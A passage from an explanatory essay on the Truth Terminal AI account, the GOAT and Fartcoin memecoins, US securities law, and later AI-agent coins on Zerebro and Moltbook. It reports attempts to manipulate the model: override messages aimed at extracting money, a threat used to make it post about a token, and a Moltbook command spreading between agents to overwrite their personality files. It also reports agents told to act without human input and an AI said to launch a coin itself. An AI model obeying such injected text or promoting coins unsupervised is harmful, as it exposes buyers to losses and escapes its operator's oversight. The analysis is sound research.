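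*A Midsummer Meme's Dream* (2025) looked more directly for manipulation. It covers 34,988 memecoins on four blockchains and follows the prices of 20,327 of them for three months, until mid-January 2025. Of these, 6,938 lost value, with a median loss of 28 percent. Another 707 more than doubled, and 171 gained over 1,000 percent. Thousands more had gone inactive, including 5,277 on BNB Smart Chain alone. This part of the study included only coins listed on a price-tracking site, so it leaves out most of those that failed within hours.

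*A Midsummer Meme's Dream* found signs of artificial growth in 82.89 percent of the coins that had gained more than 100 percent. One method was wash trading, where people trade with themselves to make a coin look busy. This is especially useful on pump.fun, where every trade moves the coin's name to the front page. In another method, which the study calls liquidity pool-based price inflation, someone makes small purchases in a shallow pool to produce a huge rise in price. Under the pool's pricing formula, about $4,100 is enough to double the price in a pool with only $10,000 of SOL. The coin's listing then shows a gain of 100 percent to buyers looking for rising coins.

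None of this shows that anyone manipulated GOAT in these ways. Truth Terminal's posts and the news coverage were a public cause of its rise, and it had a very large number of real traders. But when such manipulation is that common, a rising price is weak evidence that many people independently liked a coin.

GOAT buyers also avoided a common trap, in which a coin's developer withdraws the money that buyers have put in. In January 2026, the makers of NYC Token set up a trading pool containing only the token. As buyers added another currency to the pool, a wallet associated with the developer withdrew $2.5 million worth of it, Fortune reports. GOAT started on pump.fun, whose software sets up the pool, and its holders lost money in the usual way, by buying at prices that later buyers would not pay.

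### What the law says

In February 2025, the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission decided that typical memecoins are not securities. They relied on the Howey test, from a 1946 Supreme Court case. Under this test, a deal is an investment contract, and therefore a security, if people put money into an enterprise and reasonably expect profits from the managerial or entrepreneurial work of others. The staff argued that memecoin buyers don't pool their money to build anything and that their hoped-for profits depend on market sentiment.

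A footnote to their statement covers a role much like Truth Terminal's. If promoters mainly hype a coin on social media and get it listed on exchanges, that probably doesn't give buyers a reasonable expectation of profit from the promoters' efforts. So the more a coin depends on hype, the less likely securities law is to apply. This makes sense under the Howey test, but it leaves people who trade on hype with the least protection.

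Other federal and state agencies can still act against rug pulls and pump-and-dumps, as the legal publisher Mondaq notes, but none has the job of supervising memecoins in general. Cieplak, Fallon and colleagues (2025) wrote on a law firm's blog that it was an open question who would oversee these coins.

A year later, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures markets, issued a joint interpretation that sorts crypto assets into five categories. It took effect on 23 March 2026, according to the SEC (2026). Memecoins are "digital collectibles", as are tokens for artwork and trading cards, according to Jenner & Block's *SEC and CFTC Issue Landmark Joint Interpretation on Crypto Asset Classification*. But Dogecoin, the original memecoin, is listed with Bitcoin among 16 "digital commodities", as Orrick's *SEC Issues Interpretive Guidance on Crypto Asset Classification*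 (2026) shows. Neither type of asset is a security in itself.

The interpretation replaced the staff's statement on memecoins but kept the Howey test. According to the crypto news site The Defiant, even a coin that is not a security can become part of an investment contract if its issuers explicitly promise profits from their own managerial efforts. Orrick adds that the interpretation carries less legal weight than a formal rule but is authoritative about how the two agencies will apply existing law. Congress could settle more of this by statute, but the CLARITY Act, a bill on crypto regulation, had still not passed in mid-November 2026, according to *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over* (Daodu, 2026).

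None of these documents establishes who is responsible for a coin that a language model promotes. The model is not a legal person and owns nothing that a court could take, so a buyer who wanted compensation would have to seek it from a human. GOAT's creator is anonymous. Some holders prompted the model to talk about GOAT for profit, but they are also hard to identify. That leaves Ayrey, who is easy to find and who ran the account and approved the endorsement.

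A securities claim against Ayrey looks weak. He didn't issue the coin, and although Truth Terminal posted that it would make people rich, it didn't promise to do any managerial work to make that happen. Fraud would be a more natural accusation, but it generally requires a false or misleading statement. The endorsement called GOAT "a funny meme that has people excited", which was true. The promise of riches was much less careful, although a court might doubt that a reasonable person would rely on such a promise from Truth Terminal. Ayrey's own coins would also matter, because hiding a financial interest can make a promotion misleading. He said on launch day that people were sending him coins, and he published the amount 11 days later.

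Human promoters have come closer to legal trouble. In December 2024 an internet celebrity launched a coin called HAWK, which reached nearly $500 million and then lost more than 95 percent of its value, while insiders made $3 million. Fortune (2024) reported that she could face civil or even criminal charges, though that was before the SEC staff's statement, and the possibility of charges is not a finding of wrongdoing. Her case differed from Ayrey's because she launched the coin herself and insiders had kept a supply to sell. Either case would depend on what the people involved knew, said and sold, and an operator who used a model to write posts would still have to answer questions about the ones he approved.

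## How much of the episode was human choice?

Nearly everyone who looked into Truth Terminal accepts that a language model wrote its posts. People still disagree about whether to call it autonomous, partly because the word can mean that the model wrote the posts, chose which ones to publish, or controlled the account and the money.

### The dispute over autonomy

Horowitz and Andreessen used the word "autonomous" without qualification in October 2024, and others kept using it. Hu, Liu and Rong (2025), in an academic paper on AI agents, call Truth Terminal "an autonomous chatbot that independently manages its Twitter account" and say that it also managed its own crypto wallet. The quoted words appear in the same order in IQ.wiki's October 2024 article on Ayrey, so the phrase was probably copied from text to text. The same wiki article also quotes Ayrey as saying that he managed the wallet.

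Protos took nearly the opposite view, arguing that Ayrey personally controlled the bot and could change its code or shut it down at any moment. That is true, but it doesn't establish who came up with the jokes.

Most careful accounts fall somewhere between the two. Blockworks called the "AI agent memecoin" label half true because Ayrey approved the posts. The philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) writes in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent* that Ayrey filtered out racism but let sexual content through, and chose which posts the model replied to. This makes Blockworks' guess that he nudged the model towards Andreessen easier to believe, because he could have done so by picking Andreessen's messages for it to answer, without writing any of its replies.

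Lazar calls Ayrey "the agent's agent", someone who consults the model and then acts on its behalf. Truth Terminal could not dismiss Ayrey as a client can dismiss an agent, but the comparison does describe how things got done. Lazar reports that many people tried to trick the model into sending them money with messages written to override its instructions. He considered this pointless, since the model could act only through Ayrey and a person is presumably harder to fool that way.

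X lets users propose notes that correct a post or add context to it. In a note proposed on 20 October 2024, a user described a "semi-autonomous bot" that writes its own content, "which is curated and posted by its human creator" (Birdwatch Archive, 2024). This description fits the evidence better than most of the press coverage did.

In October 2024 Ayrey wrote that Truth Terminal "writes all of its own tweets" and that "I do not inject messaging into its prompting", according to The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token*. The first statement fits everything else known about the tweets' wording. The second is hard to reconcile with launch day, when he told the model about GOAT and asked whether it endorsed the coin. He may have meant only that he gave it no hidden instructions, since he asked in public. But the model continues whatever text it is given, so a question from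 its operator affects its answer whether or not he asks it publicly.

In his interview with Agnew, he said he was "unclear on where the agent is". He suggested it might be the model, which he said had persuaded him to act on its behalf through its humor and "stickiness". Or it might be the ideas, which people found compelling enough to make coins about, or the bot as a whole, including his own selection of branches. In a post that IQ.wiki quotes, he added the crypto market itself, which he called an "emergent collective superintelligence" of bots and humans. Almost none of these suggestions places the agency in a particular person who made a particular decision.

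Andy Ayrey's claim that the model persuaded him is believable in a modest sense, since he probably wouldn't have built an image tool for a model that wrote dull text. But he had trained it on his own messages, kept a faulty version because it made him laugh, and picked the continuations he liked best, so it would be strange if the text didn't appeal to him.

Outsiders couldn't check any of this. A post on X looks the same whether a program sent it or a person typed it, and Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* points out that agents like Truth Terminal "cannot prove their autonomy". Nous, an AI developer, presented an X account of its own as a remedy. It put the account's login details and the private key to a crypto wallet inside secure hardware, so that only the program could post from the account or spend from the wallet. Even with this kind of proof, an account would still owe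 a good deal to the people who chose the model, its training text and its instructions.

### Who did what

People shaped the episode by designing the models, choosing among their outputs, and amplifying those outputs, including by repeating them, funding them and trading on them. The table shows what the models did and what people did at each stage.

| Stage | What a model produced | What people decided | Quality of the evidence |
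|---|---|---|---|
| Backrooms text | The Goatse conversation | Ayrey set up the prompts and ran the site | Fair: passages survive, but the opening prompt is unknown |
| Mock paper | An unknown share of the wording | Ayrey picked the theme and published the paper | Good on publication, poor on who wrote what |
| Training set | Claude's side of the chats and the Backrooms transcripts | Ayrey wrote his own side, assembled the file and kept the faulty result | Weak: mostly Ayrey's recollections |
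| Choice of posts | The drafts | Ayrey chose branches, replies and what to hold back | Good that he chose, very poor on how much he rejected |
| Grant | The requests and the replies to Andreessen | Andreessen offered and paid; Ayrey made the wallet | Strong: public posts, and both men confirm the payment |
| Coin | The name | An anonymous person created it | Strong on timing, none on identity |
| Endorsement | The wording | Traders brought up the coin; Ayrey asked about it and approved the post | Strong on public messages, weak on private ones |
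| Trading | More posts about GOAT | Traders bought and sold, some of them using bots | Strong on prices, weak on motives |

At every stage the models generated text, and people or the programs they ran did everything else. Ayrey made nearly all the early decisions, but thousands of strangers made the later ones, and he had no control over most of those.

The first three rows are mainly about design. The LessWrong reconstruction says Ayrey never acted on the promise to step in if a Backrooms conversation got out of hand. If so, the two copies of Claude deserve more of the credit for the gospel. But the reconstruction gives no source for this and already carries a correction about how Ayrey used Claude, so the point is uncertain. It also says he drafted the mock paper with help from another copy of Claude that had taken no part in the Backrooms conversations. In that case, the copy that helped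 turn the joke into a theory was an ordinary writing assistant working on a subject Ayrey had given it.

The reconstruction also says Ayrey significantly raised the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks unlikely words. If two words have probabilities of 90 and 10 percent, doubling the temperature makes them 75 and 25 percent, so the text gets stranger. Anthropic's developer interface didn't let users raise Claude 3's temperature above the default, but he could have raised it for a Llama model he ran himself.

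Accounts also disagree about what was in the training set. In a podcast translated by ChainCatcher, Andreessen said he believed Ayrey had included the complete works of the philosopher Nick Land, along with the media theorists Jean Baudrillard and Marshall McLuhan. The reconstruction's list includes none of them. Andreessen may have misremembered, or he may have recognised these writers' ideas in the model's posts. Claude can discuss all three, so their ideas could have entered the training set through the chats.

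The table's last row slightly understates the role of machines. Lazar describes swarms of automated accounts on X that look for popular memes, draw attention to them and promote new coins named after them. He also assumes that trading bots were involved. People set up and funded these programs, but they didn't make each decision to post or buy.

### How selection can look like intent

The LessWrong reconstruction describes the episode as a machine pursuing an aim. It concedes that the model had no inherent desire, but says that the model used the attention it got "to achieve its goals". The sequence of events could easily give the same impression. In July, Truth Terminal talked about launching a token. In October, it named a creature and endorsed a coin named after the creature that night. But selection can produce much of this impression even if the model had no plan.

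Suppose that each completion has a probability p of containing a striking line, and that the operator reads n completions before choosing one. If the completions are independent, the chance that at least one of them has such a line is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose, with invented figures, that each completion has a 2 percent chance of being striking. Someone who publishes the first completion then has a 2 percent chance of a striking post. Someone who picks the best of 20 has a 33 percent chance, and someone who picks the best of 100 has an 87 percent chance. The same model would look dull on X in the first case and inspired in the last.

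The effect on a series of posts is much larger. If each draft had a 2 percent chance of carrying a story forward, the chance of five in a row doing so would be about 3 in a billion. With 100 drafts to choose from each time, the chance would be about 49 percent (0.87⁵). The resulting story looks like a plan, but neither the model nor the operator needs one. The operator only has to pick the draft that follows most amusingly from the last post.

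Truth Terminal's drafts weren't independent of one another, because its earlier posts were part of its input and kept it on the same subject. This helps explain why it looked so single-minded, but also makes it harder to tell how much Ayrey's choices mattered.

Max Woolf, a data scientist who used language models to write joke tweets, estimated in 2020 that 30 to 40 percent of the newer model's output was usable, compared with 5 to 10 percent of GPT-2's (quoted on Willison's blog). At those rates, Woolf would have needed an average of about three drafts per usable tweet with the newer model and 10 to 20 with GPT-2. Truth Terminal was a later model trained for this sort of humor, so its rate may have been higher. Still, someone curating for jokes would normally discard most of the text.

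Ayrey's time limited how carefully he could select posts. Andreessen recalled that the account posted very often. If it posted 20 times a day and Ayrey read 100 drafts of 30 words for each post, he would have read 60,000 words a day, which takes about four hours. He probably selected lightly most of the time and took more care over important posts, such as the replies to Andreessen or the endorsement.

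Readers also helped select which of Truth Terminal's plans became famous. Besides the coin, its plans included a film about the "Goatse Singularity" and, according to Andreessen, a server farm in a lush forest where it could live by a stream. People remember the coin as the plan because somebody carried it out, whereas the other two never happened.

### What the model had to supply

The operator can't publish something the model never writes, so if p is zero, the formula gives zero however many drafts the operator reads. Truth Terminal wrote the name "Goatseus Maximus", and nobody is known to have suggested it. It also promised to manifest the creature into existence, which was a very clear invitation to traders.

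The formula also gives a rough idea of how good the model must have been. For an operator who reads 100 drafts to have an even chance of finding a good enough line, the model has to produce one about 0.7 percent of the time. If it produced one only once in a million drafts, he would need to read nearly 700,000. So unless Ayrey was extremely lucky or patient, Truth Terminal must have been fairly likely to write something of this kind. The exact phrase could still have been very improbable, because many other silly names would have worked just as well.

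Someone who selects an AI's output decides what readers see but doesn't create it, much as a magazine editor chooses cartoons without drawing them. Lazar goes further about the Backrooms and thinks the researchers caused its text and pictures only "in an attenuated sense". This seems reasonable for a conversation that ran unattended, but less so for Truth Terminal, because Ayrey had written much of its training text himself. That gives him a better claim to some of the credit than someone who only selected its output.

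The model seems to deserve most of the credit for the wording of the name, and Ayrey some of it for a training set full of Goatse jokes. Someone else made GOAT, choosing the phrase from nearly four months of posts. Ayrey would have had no particular reason to think of it as a coin's name when he approved it.

### If one of them had been missing

Another way to judge each person's contribution is to ask what would have happened in October 2024 without them. All the answers are inferences, and some have more evidence than others.

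If Ayrey had refused to publish the endorsement, GOAT would still have existed, because someone had created it more than two hours earlier. It would probably have had a short run among traders who followed the account and then faded, as nearly all such coins do. A later post gives some idea of what an endorsement could do by itself. On 21 October, Truth Terminal briefly endorsed a coin called $Russell, and its price rose by 30 percent within hours, according to the LessWrong reconstruction. GOAT rose many times more, so its endorsement probably mattered most because it completed a story about an AI and its own joke. If Ayrey had rejected the original post about the creature, nobody would have had the name to use for a coin.

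He could also have approved everything. He was filtering out racism, so the model must have been producing some. In 2016 Microsoft had to shut down its Twitter chatbot Tay within 16 hours of releasing it, after it picked up racist and extremist messages from users. An unfiltered Truth Terminal would probably have run into similar trouble within its first four months and put off respectable supporters. If so, Ayrey's filter helped the account survive long enough to become valuable.

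Truth Terminal had a few dozen followers when Andreessen found it. This suggests that without him it would have stayed a favorite of a small group of AI enthusiasts for much longer, and a coin based on it would probably have stayed small. Lazar notes that before GOAT took off, someone launched a coin in honor of Fi, another AI account on X, and it failed. That failure shows that an AI account with a coin was not enough, though it is only one case and Fi differed from Truth Terminal in other ways.

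Andreessen's attention probably mattered more than his money. GOAT cost less than $2 to create, and none of his $50,000 grant is known to have gone into it. The grant mattered to the coin mainly because it made a good headline, and the thread that brought the story to a wider public in October began with the grant. Someone else with a large following might eventually have discovered the account, since it was funny and people were already sharing screenshots of similar text.

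Without the anonymous creator, somebody else would very probably have made the coin. This is an inference from how cheap it was to make and how many people were waiting for one. By the same formula, if 1,000 traders saw the post and each had a 0.2 percent chance of making a coin from it that day, the chance that at least one would is 86 percent. These numbers are also invented, but the real ones could be a good deal lower and still make a coin likely within a few days. Lazar adds that Ayrey had signalled in August that he meant to do something similar.

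The coin's creator therefore took an essential step that almost anyone in the audience could have taken. Another coin might not have done as well, though. Memecoin buyers try to guess what other buyers will choose, and a launch on another day, or two rival versions within the same hour, might have divided them.

If a comedian had written the same posts and everybody knew it, Andreessen probably would not have paid, since he and Ayrey both say that he checked whether the bot was genuine. Traders would also have had one less reason to pick this coin. Blockworks wrote that investors could justify buying GOAT over millions of other memecoins because it was "months in the making by AI agents".

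A typo came close to testing whether GOAT's price depended on the belief that an AI was writing the posts. On 20 October 2024, Truth Terminal posted that "grouops of meditating monks" had seen images of Goatse. Users who had never seen an AI make a typo decided that a person must be writing the posts, and The Defiant reports that GOAT fell by nearly 60 percent, to as low as $0.21 the next day. Lazar, who puts the peak before the fall at $0.52, also blames the typo. By 25 October the price had reached $0.85.

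The traders' reasoning was poor because language models can make spelling mistakes. Ayrey explained that Truth Terminal's spelling got worse the longer it read Twitter, because it started to write like the people it was reading. If anything, the typo is weak evidence that he wasn't tidying up the model's wording, since he would probably have corrected it.

The size of the fall gives a rough estimate of what machine authorship was worth to the coin. Suppose that GOAT was worth V with a machine author and W with a human one, and that traders thought the author was a machine with probability q. The price would then be

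qV + (1 − q)W

The price is an average of V and W, so it can't be lower than both. If V was $0.52 and the price fell to $0.21, W was at most $0.21. On these assumptions, a human author would have reduced GOAT's value by at least 60 percent. The real figure could be smaller, because coins often fall after a peak and Ayrey's disclosure of his own holdings at about the same time may also have affected the price. Still, the inference that GOAT would have been much smaller with a human author has better support than the others. It might not have failed completely, since some memecoins, such as Dogecoin, have done very well with no AI involved.

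These answers can't be turned into percentages of credit. If GOAT needed the model's phrase, Ayrey's approval and Andreessen's attention, then removing any one of them would have prevented most of what happened, so each could be given nearly all the credit. It makes more sense to ask who could easily have been replaced. Someone else could easily have created the coin, but Ayrey could not easily have been replaced, because he had made the model and he alone decided what it published.

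### The missing drafts

Amplification is by far the best documented part of the human role, because X posts are timestamped and the blockchain records every trade. The main gaps are the name of the coin's creator, any private messages among the people involved, and what the traders were thinking.

Much less is known about the design. The general method is clear and some of the prompts are public, but only a copy of the training file would show whether Ayrey was right about the oversampling error and whether the file included Nick Land's writing.

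The biggest gap in the evidence is the log of rejected completions, which Ayrey has not published. The logs he sent to Andreessen or put on the Infinite Backrooms site show only the completions he kept. He told Pirate Wires that he held some things back, but nobody outside the project can say whether he rejected one draft in ten or 99 in 100.

Human choice matters most for the endorsement, because Ayrey looked through several possible answers before approving it. If 19 out of 20 answers endorsed the coin, his approval was close to a formality, and almost anyone running the account without a firm rule against promoting coins would have published the same thing. If only three did, he more or less made the endorsement himself, using the model's words. He later remarked that every one of the model's branches was promoting coins, which suggests the first case. But by then traders had been sending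 it many messages about coins, so his remark is weak evidence about the first evening.

Ayrey may still be able to find out if he has kept the model and its input from 10 October. He could rerun his question 400 times and count the answers, which would show how often the model gives each one to within about five percentage points.

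## Did other AI accounts and coins repeat it?

Over the two years after October 2024, people made many more coins out of machine-written text, and some built AI accounts specifically to copy Truth Terminal. Nobody can rerun the original events with a different model or operator, but these later cases help show whether GOAT was a single accident.

### Fartcoin

Fartcoin appeared about a week after GOAT. According to McGrath's *Ew* (2024), an article in Fortune, the idea came from Truth Terminal and an unidentified person made the coin on pump.fun. CoinMarketCap's *Fartcoin price* lists the coin's lowest price as about $0.0000047, on 18 October 2024. That is roughly the price at which pump.fun starts every coin, and it made the entire supply worth less than $5,000.

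Fartcoin's market value passed $1 billion in mid-December. Its price had nearly doubled in a week when traders were selling off other memecoins, and GOAT had already lost more than half its value. Fartcoin peaked on 19 January 2025 at $2.61 a token, or $2.6 billion for the whole supply, though Pirate Wires gives $2.4 billion. Some of the Fartcoin in Truth Terminal's wallet was sold two days later, when the price was still near its peak.

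Fartcoin has also held its value better than GOAT. Later in 2025 it more than doubled in a month and rose back above $1 billion, according to The Defiant's *Fartcoin Reclaims $1 Billion Market Capitalization*. On 12 August 2026 it was worth $133.76 million, as Edgeman (2026) reported in *Fartcoin Self Reported Market Cap Reaches $133.76 Million (FARTCOIN)*. That was 95 percent below its peak but nearly ten times GOAT's value that day.

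Fartcoin's name needed no explaining, whereas buyers had to know about an old shock site to get the joke in GOAT's. Wylie Aronow, a co-founder of the NFT company Yuga Labs who held some Fartcoin, called it the "easiest AI token for a normie to grok". Its rise showed that a coin could reach a billion dollars without Goatse or a religion. But Fartcoin had the same model and operator behind it as GOAT, and a crowd of traders was already watching for the next coin. It is therefore good evidence that Truth Terminal's success was repeatable, but weak evidence that any other account could have done the same.

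### The pressure on Truth Terminal

Pirate Wires reports that scammers and fans made thousands of memecoins in Truth Terminal's honor, messaged the account nonstop, and sent tokens to its wallet as advertising. Giving away a coin that nobody else wants costs almost nothing. Blockworks describes entrepreneurs and influencers who also tried to nudge the model towards their platforms and protocols.

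Pirate Wires says this strategy worked for Fartcoin. Its early buyers had sent part of the supply to Truth Terminal's wallet, according to Squiffs in *Fartcoin is the Latest Truth Terminal Memecoin to Soar*. But many other promoters did the same without success, so the gift can't be what set Fartcoin apart. SCOOP was based on an AI-written idea from the Backrooms, and its makers gave Truth Terminal half the supply, but its highest known total value was about $14 million, 1 percent of GOAT's peak.

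At least once, someone got Truth Terminal to post about a token by making a threat that involved a bathtub and a microwave. If Ayrey was still approving every post at the time, he approved that one.

The filter that Ayrey eventually added against crypto messages would have had to be strict to make much difference. If 90 of every 100 messages were about crypto and the filter caught 80 percent of those, the model would still receive 18 crypto messages and 10 others, making crypto 64 percent of the total. Catching 95 percent would cut that share to 31 percent.

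### Zerebro

Zerebro was an attempt to build something like Truth Terminal. The paper that describes it, *Memes, Markets, and Machines*, is dated 29 October 2024, 19 days after GOAT's launch. It lists Jeffy Yu and "GPT-o1", an OpenAI model, as its authors, much as Ayrey had credited Claude.

According to the paper, the makers fine-tuned a language model on conversations scraped from the Infinite Backrooms and on what they call "schizophrenic responses", to make its writing fragmented and unpredictable. The model posted on X, Telegram and Warpcast. To give it a memory, the software turned each conversation into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then found the five past conversations most similar to the current one and added them to the model's input. The paper's code for this sets up storage for lists of 768 numbers, but the OpenAI program the paper names produces lists of 1,536,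 so the code would not have worked as printed.

Zerebro differed most from Truth Terminal in how its coin was created. Its makers gave it a Solana wallet with a little SOL and software that lets a model operate a computer's screen, mouse and keyboard. They say the model then went to pump.fun, filled in the details of a token, launched it and promoted it online. If so, within three weeks a program had done what GOAT's anonymous creator did. But people had supplied the wallet, the money and the tools, and the paper includes no log or transaction record of the launch for readers to check.

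The paper measures very little. It sets out to assess the diversity and coherence of Zerebro's writing, then reports success without giving any scores. It calls engagement "high" without giving a figure. The only result with a number is the coin's market capitalization of $13 million, which the paper attributes to memes and herd behavior without comparing the coin with any other. The paper ends with the makers' plans for investment products built around the token, which gave them a financial reason to make Zerebro sound impressive.

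Zerebro's value almost certainly rose well above $13 million later, since *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* found one wallet that had made $20.1 million from the coin. By the end of February 2026, 23.7 percent of the 222,433 wallets in the study had made money on Zerebro and 65.8 percent had lost money. Copying the formula could evidently attract many buyers.

### The boom in AI-agent tokens

Many others tried to repeat it. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* classed 1,035 of more than 1,900 AI-branded crypto projects as trading or investment agents. By September 2025, users had launched over 17,000 agents on Virtuals Protocol, a platform where people create an agent along with a token for it.

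The largest project in the study was ai16z, whose name is a pun on Andreessen's firm, a16z. Its token reached $2.7 billion on 9 January 2025, about twice GOAT's peak, though the fund its agent was supposed to trade with never held more than $23 million. A smaller project, Axelrod, peaked at $22.7 million and never had more than $2,244 under management. At those prices, buyers can't have been paying for the agents' investments.

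The tokens in the study fell an average of 93 percent from their peaks, most of which came around the turn of the year, and every token fell at least 88 percent. SOL fell at most 54 percent over the same period. By the end of February 2026, the 925,323 wallets the study tracked had lost a combined $191.7 million. Holders were ahead overall in only two of the 11 projects, Truth Terminal (by $24.1 million) and Zerebro (by $8.4 million). Memecoins earn no income, so these gains must either have come from people outside the count, such as customers of ordinary exchanges, or exist only on paper.

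*Toward Web 4.0* (2026) looked at 13 listed agent projects and found that Virtuals' own currency, at $409 million, made up about 90 percent of their combined value. Most tokens for individual applications were worth less than $1 million. Trading in Virtuals' agent tokens runs through that currency, so it benefits from demand for any of them.

The agents were also less autonomous than the marketing suggested. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* examined ten prominent projects and found that only three traded with pooled money. Four had public wallets, but the researchers couldn't tell whether a program or a person had started each transaction, because a blockchain records only that the wallet's key was used. The team behind ElizaOS, the software that ai16z's agent ran on, told them that language models "cannot trade well" without human insight. Developers at Virtuals said that few agents on their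 platform were technically advanced. All three researchers have ties to crypto companies, which makes these unflattering findings more believable.

### Moltbook and the Church of Molt

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026 as a Reddit-like forum meant only for AI agents. Most of them ran on OpenClaw, free software that prompts a language model every few hours to check the site and decide whether to post. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that more than 150,000 agents registered within three days.

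On 29 January one AI agent's account announced that "The Church of Molt is open" and that 63 "Prophet seats" remained. The religion, Crustafarianism, used lobsters shedding their shells as a metaphor for consciousness. It gained five tenets, a lobster god and a scripture of 112 verses. According to BitDegree, the agent's owner said on X that the AI had designed the faith, built its website and begun evangelizing while the owner was asleep.

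Crustafarianism had a small following on Moltbook, despite its fame elsewhere. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) found 153 posts and 51 subscribers in its forum, on a site where agents wrote 137,485 posts in nine days. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found that one agent wrote most of the posts about the religion. The church also offered a command that would overwrite an agent's personality file with its gospel, but other agents wrote fewer than ten of the posts that passed the command on.

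Traders responded much as they had in 2024. CRUST and MEMEOTHY, two coins based on the religion, passed $3 million, ForkLog reports. MOLT, a coin named after the site, reached $93 million, then fell 75 percent to about $23 million, according to DL News' *What is Moltbook?*. On the price-tracking site DEX Screener, one token's description calls Crustafarianism the "first AI created neo religion", although the Goatse Gospel is nearly two years older.

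### Separating the agents from their owners

Researchers disagreed about how much of this was the agents' own work. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) treats Moltbook as a society with no human users. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that owners write the files that set an agent's beliefs, style and posting rules, and compares the agents to programmable personas. Owners can write these files without prompting any particular post, and it is harder to find out which posts people did prompt.

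Li cites the security company Wiz, which found only about 17,000 human accounts behind 1.5 million registered agents. The security researcher Gal Nagli told Fortune (2026) that he had used his own agent to register a million users.

Li's method for detecting human involvement relies on timing. An agent that OpenClaw wakes on a schedule should post at fairly even intervals, whereas a person prompts it whenever they feel like it. For each account, Li calculated

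coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

Gaps of 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5 hours average 4 hours and give a coefficient of 0.16. Gaps of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 16 hours, as from someone who posts all evening and then goes to bed, also average 4 hours but give a coefficient of 1.5. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced.

The data covered 14 days and 55,932 agents, of which 9,838 had posted often enough to classify. Li classified 15.3 percent of these as autonomous, 54.8 percent as human-influenced and the rest as unclear. Li also traced six of Moltbook's best-known themes to their first posts, and none came from a clearly autonomous account. The account that founded Crustafarianism posted at irregular intervals. Li also argues that the founding post's absurd humor is typical of human writing, but this is a poor argument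 because Claude had written equally absurd scripture in 2024.

Posting times are an imperfect guide to whether a person controls an account. Purely random posting gives a coefficient of about 1, so an agent that reacts to unpredictable events can look human-influenced even when nobody prompts it. Li's test can also miss human control. Papadopoulos and colleagues found seven accounts promoting a Moltbook forum at such regular, synchronised intervals that one person was probably running them all, but the test would tend to class accounts like these as autonomous.

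Li checked the method mainly against a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Accounts with irregular timing made up 87.7 percent of those that posted in the first six hours, which Li takes as confirmation that people were running them. But Li also writes that the scheduled agents came back before the human operators did, so the 15.3 percent figure is best treated as a rough estimate. The broader conclusion, that people were heavily involved in Moltbook's most famous posts, has more support.

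Some of that support comes from Zhang and colleagues, who found that activity peaked during North American and European business hours, even though language models don't need sleep. They also found signs of coordination, such as shared naming patterns or duplicate posts, in 13.7 percent of agents. Three of the four highest-scoring posts in their data came from accounts called SlimeZone, EnronEnjoyer and MilkMan. In Li's data, these three accounts and one other wrote about a third of all comments. They posted nearly all of these on a single day, often within seconds of one another.

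Papadopoulos and colleagues looked for ideas that spread from one agent to the next. They searched posts up to 18 March 2026 for language such as "you must share" and had a model check the results, which left about 2,000 attempts to spread a message, by some 400 authors. A few agents did repost the messages, but they stopped soon after the original accounts stopped posting, so there was no sign that agents were passing the ideas on among themselves. Crustafarianism came closest to an exception. Other agents kept posting about it for a while after its main promoter slowed down, though some of those agents' owners may have heard about it in the news.

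### What agents can do now

Truth Terminal needed Ayrey to publish posts or spend coins, but AI agents in general no longer have those limits. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes an experiment in which some agents on Moltbook had instructions to use their own judgment and "not wait for human input". *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) reports that by February 2026 agents had their own token markets and could hire people for physical tasks through a service called RentAHuman.

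On Moltbook, an agent could create tokens by posting a short command in a fixed format, which an outside service read before issuing the tokens. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) found that such commands made up three of the ten largest topics on the site. No person had to publish the text or make the coin, as Ayrey and a stranger had done for GOAT.

So far people have mostly used this ability for spam. Zhang and colleagues found one operation that posted the same minting command 2,411 times under 136 names. Papadopoulos and colleagues had to discard half of their 1.4 million posts because they mentioned a single heavily spammed token. Based on a small sample, *Form Without Function* (2026) suggests that the agents' posts had little effect on real trading, since several of the transactions they mentioned took place well before the posts.

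### What recurred

| Coin | Source of the idea | Who made the coin | Highest known value | Latest known value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOAT | Truth Terminal | An anonymous person | $1.36 billion | $10 million (November 2026) |
| Fartcoin | Truth Terminal | An unidentified person | $2.6 billion | $134 million (August 2026) |
| SCOOP | A Backrooms transcript | Traders | About $14 million | Unknown |
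| Zerebro | The project's makers | The AI, according to its makers | Over $13 million | Unknown |
| CRUST and MEMEOTHY | An agent on Moltbook, with an unknown amount of human help | Unknown | Over $3 million | Unknown |
| MOLT | The name of the site | Unknown | $93 million to over $100 million | About $23 million (early 2026) |

People turned machine-written text into coins again within days of GOAT's launch and were still doing it in 2026. Whenever an AI project became famous, traders soon had a coin for it, and its price generally collapsed after peaking. Supporters also kept crediting the AIs with more independence than anyone could confirm.

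The size of GOAT's success was much harder to repeat. GOAT and Fartcoin, which both came from Truth Terminal, were the only coins in this group based on a machine-written joke to pass $1 billion. Ai16z also passed $1 billion, but people had designed it as an investment project. Fartcoin was a rare success among the thousands of coins made in Truth Terminal's honor.

More AI involvement did not produce a bigger coin. Crustafarianism had Moltbook, a site full of agents, to spread it and press coverage around the world, yet its coins are only known to have passed $3 million, less than a four-hundredth of GOAT's peak. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because by 2026 the memecoin market had been through several scandals and an AI religion was no longer new. Still, if independent machines made GOAT valuable, Moltbook should have produced a much larger coin.

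## Why did the idea spread?

According to Ayrey, the joke was catchy enough to spread like an infection. Others see it as hyperstition, a prophecy that came true because people acted on it. A less flattering explanation is that memecoin traders are always short of new stories and Truth Terminal gave them one. All three could be partly true, but they imply different things about when the joke should have spread and what people should have copied.

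### A catchy idea

Ayrey's phrase "memetic contagion" compares ideas to viruses. In Pirate Wires' version of the theory, a religion is a bundle of memes.

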